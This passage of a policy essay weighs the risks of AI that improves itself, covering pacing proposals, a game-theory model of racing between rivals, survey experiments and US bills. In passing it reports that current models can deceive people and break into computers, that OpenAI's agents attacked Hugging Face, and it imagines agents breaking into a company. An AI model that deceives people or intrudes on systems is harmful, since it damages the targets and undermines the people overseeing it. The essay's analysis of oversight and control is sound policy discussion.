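Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make society more resilient and to gather better evidence of how AI fails. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because that would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from September 2025, they were puzzled that readers had come round to their view after GPT-5's disappointing release. They thought one product should not change anyone's mind about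 the long-term course of AI. By the same standard, the impressive models of 2026 don't prove them wrong.

The speed of adoption inside AI companies is better evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. At Anthropic, Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it in five months. A self-improvement loop needs only a handful of companies to change their habits, and these companies are unusually eager to. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about how slowly the results would reach hospitals, ministries and everyone else.

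### Why some preparation has to come early

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell instead compared AI development to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe on arrival. This comparison is fairer than Ng's, because companies are spending enormous sums to build machines that outdo people, while nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars. Conitzer quotes Russell's remark that researchers were only beginning to understand simple decision-making machines, let alone ones that design their own successors, and isn't sure they understand the simple ones much better now.

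Russell's reply shows that people should prepare before such machines arrive, but not how long before. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks it was possible to start too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers had no good use for the extra time. He compared studying the dangers of advanced AI in that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so researchers can study those dangers directly. Amodei's company benefited from not slowing down in 2023, which is a reason to be wary of his account, but the problem he describes also made preparation nearly useless in 1965.

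Some research would help with both nearer harms and a possible runaway. Conitzer describes a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He doubts that judges would often overrule such a label, and expects people to find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for a more capable one. Better ways to question a machine's advice would help the defendant now and might later help an AI company. Incident reports and independent audits also have many uses besides guarding against a runaway.

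The two camps can also campaign together. In September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a letter asking the US Senate for binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits of advanced AI (ARI, 2026). The other signatories included the Future of Life Institute and two groups that mostly deal with everyday harms, Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media.

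The overlap is limited. A method for checking that a rival country hasn't started a secret training run doesn't help someone who has lost a job to AI, and a fairer hiring algorithm won't contain a thousand agents that are breaking into another company. Researchers who choose between projects like these have to decide which matters more.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the complaint about distraction. They were run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all on one theme: existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the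 style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

The participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The extinction headlines did raise people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

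| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | First | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability (1–5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1–10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

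The p-value is the chance of an effect at least this large if the headlines did nothing, and Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing dozens of hypotheses. Only the first result meets the usual standard of 0.05, and it goes against the distraction theory. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment would be the best evidence for distraction, but it just misses that standard and didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

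This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about bias or jobs. It is much weaker evidence about laboratories and governments, because they have to divide limited funding between problems, while a person can become more worried about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

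Campaigners who fear a runaway may even persuade more people by talking about nearer harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They think people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. Their results are about persuasion and can't show which danger is greater.

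### What Chan and colleagues ask governments to do

Chan and colleagues prioritize finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to control its pace, and preparing society for a possible runaway.

Governments know too little because companies use their newest systems internally first. Existing reporting laws either don't cover this use properly or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the extent to which compute, data and slow experiments limit their research, what share of research contributions comes from AI, and how fast algorithms are improving. Companies would also explain how they decide to give AI a larger role in research, and who supervises it. Governments could go further and have outsiders test a model before a company uses it internally, or station auditors in the company, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission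 keeps inspectors at power plants. The strictest rules would apply only to companies with the most capable research systems.

Governments could control the pace by allowing a company to continue only if it monitors its automated research well, or by limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Data centres could prepare to pause particular jobs, and companies could run risky tests on networks with no outside connection. Chan and colleagues also want countries to share reports of incidents, rehearse a runaway in war games and fund research into verifying international agreements. Governments could also steer research, for example with prizes or free compute for work on safety and neglected diseases.

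Limiting capability growth would require a better way to measure it than anyone has now. Even METR, with its unusual access, couldn't establish whether Anthropic's pace had doubled, so a company accused of breaking a twofold limit could reasonably deny it. Researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed had the same worry about red lines. AI researchers would have to develop the measurements and verification methods first.

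Preparing society would include emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, and better medical defences against engineered viruses. Chan and colleagues also want legal limits on how governments use AI, and AI tools that help citizens detect and challenge misuse. Much of this would appeal to people who put nearer harms first, since workers are already worried about their jobs and governments already use AI. The measures to control the pace are harder to justify if no runaway is coming, because they would still delay useful AI.

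### When a rival faces the same choice

A company or country may want to hold back but go ahead anyway because it expects a rival to go ahead. At an AI safety event in October 2026, some people called this a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Others disagreed, so Conitzer, who attended the event and works on game theory, wrote down a simple two-player game to find out who was right.

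Each player decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives that player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of r, which both players suffer equally. The outcome also depends on whether a second attempt adds to the danger:

| Choices | Payoffs if a second attempt doubles the risk | Payoffs if a second attempt adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both start | 1 − 2r each | 1 − r each |
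| Only one starts | 1 − r for the starter, −r for the other | 1 − r for the starter, −r for the other |
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 each |

If a second attempt doubles the risk, starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the rival does. A selfish player therefore starts whenever r is below 1. Both then end up with 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 they would get if neither started when r is above ½. So this is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when r is between ½ and 1. At r = ¾, for example, each player ends up with −½ instead of 0. At r = ¼, both start and each gains ½, so there is no dilemma. At r = 1½, starting lowers a player's own payoff by ½, so neither has a reason to start.

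A second attempt might add no risk if self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. In that case the game is never a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is below 1, both players start and both gain, but if r is above 1, each does best by copying the other. At r = 1½, for example, a player whose rival has started gets −½ by starting too and −1½ by staying out. If the rival holds back, the player gets −½ by starting and 0 by staying out. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, because two hunters can catch a stag only if each trusts the other to help. Conitzer prefers the story of two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is already burning candles, the other is no safer without them.

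He expects the truth is somewhere in between. If a second attempt adds half as much risk as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when r is between ⅔ and 1, and a Stag Hunt when r is between 1 and 2.

The two games need different remedies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement, so the agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so reliable verification may be enough. If a second attempt adds no risk, a player should hold back whenever the chance that the rival will start is below 1 − 1/r. This threshold is 1/3 at r = 1.5 and 9/10 at r = 10, so players need less trust in each other when they think self-improvement is more dangerous.

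But the players may disagree about r. A player who estimates it at ¼ will start regardless of what the others do. A rival who estimates it at 1½ would prefer that nobody started, but will join in once the optimist has started if a second attempt adds no risk. A single optimist can therefore lead everyone else to start, so shared evidence about the danger is valuable even without a treaty.

The game leaves out a great deal, including third players and the chance to stop halfway. Real companies also hand over research to AI gradually, rather than by pressing a single button. Conitzer suggests that an agreed red line could turn this gradual process into a clear decision.

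### What Anthropic has tried

In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was improving much faster by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then common limits among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with countries such as China. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that month and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Conitzer.

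Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

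The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, was less impressed. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the delay. Anthropic is continuing its other research, so the model that starts training in January can use whatever the company discovers in the meantime.

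Amodei also proposed a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new frontier model to develop the next one. This lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. Anthropic will experiment with 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law should begin with 60 to 90. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, explain that the effect is modest because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, with auditors to check it.

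| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
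| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

These numbers are less independent than they look, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their proposal on its blog. The group wants a full pause, and Lifland stresses that his estimates for waiting periods are very uncertain. But even without the model, one can see that a company gains little time by delaying one step of its research while the rest continues.

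A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, which is short of Amodei's target of an extra year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver ought to stop. Even Larsen and Dean think their year would most likely not be enough by itself, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

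Counting days does undervalue the training delay in one respect, because its stated purpose was to make one model safer, and six weeks could be plenty of time to fix a known security weakness. The delay might also persuade rivals that Anthropic is willing to hold back. That would matter in a Stag Hunt, but only if outsiders can confirm what the company is doing. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, who could confirm it.

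Amodei and Lifland disagree more deeply about a pause. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard for an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland's plan is better if making AI safe takes many years, but it depends much more on China's cooperation.

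### What Congress might require

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but a runaway could begin with a model a company never releases.

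The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, comes closest to what Chan and colleagues have in mind. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if the draft became law in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out research projects by then that take people months.

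Anthropic has been inconsistent on the legislation. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block both releases and training. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed with him about state laws and liability.

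The White House has given frontier companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Long before any of the three bills took effect, auditors could start collecting the evidence needed for a speed limit, though they can't slow a runaway by themselves.
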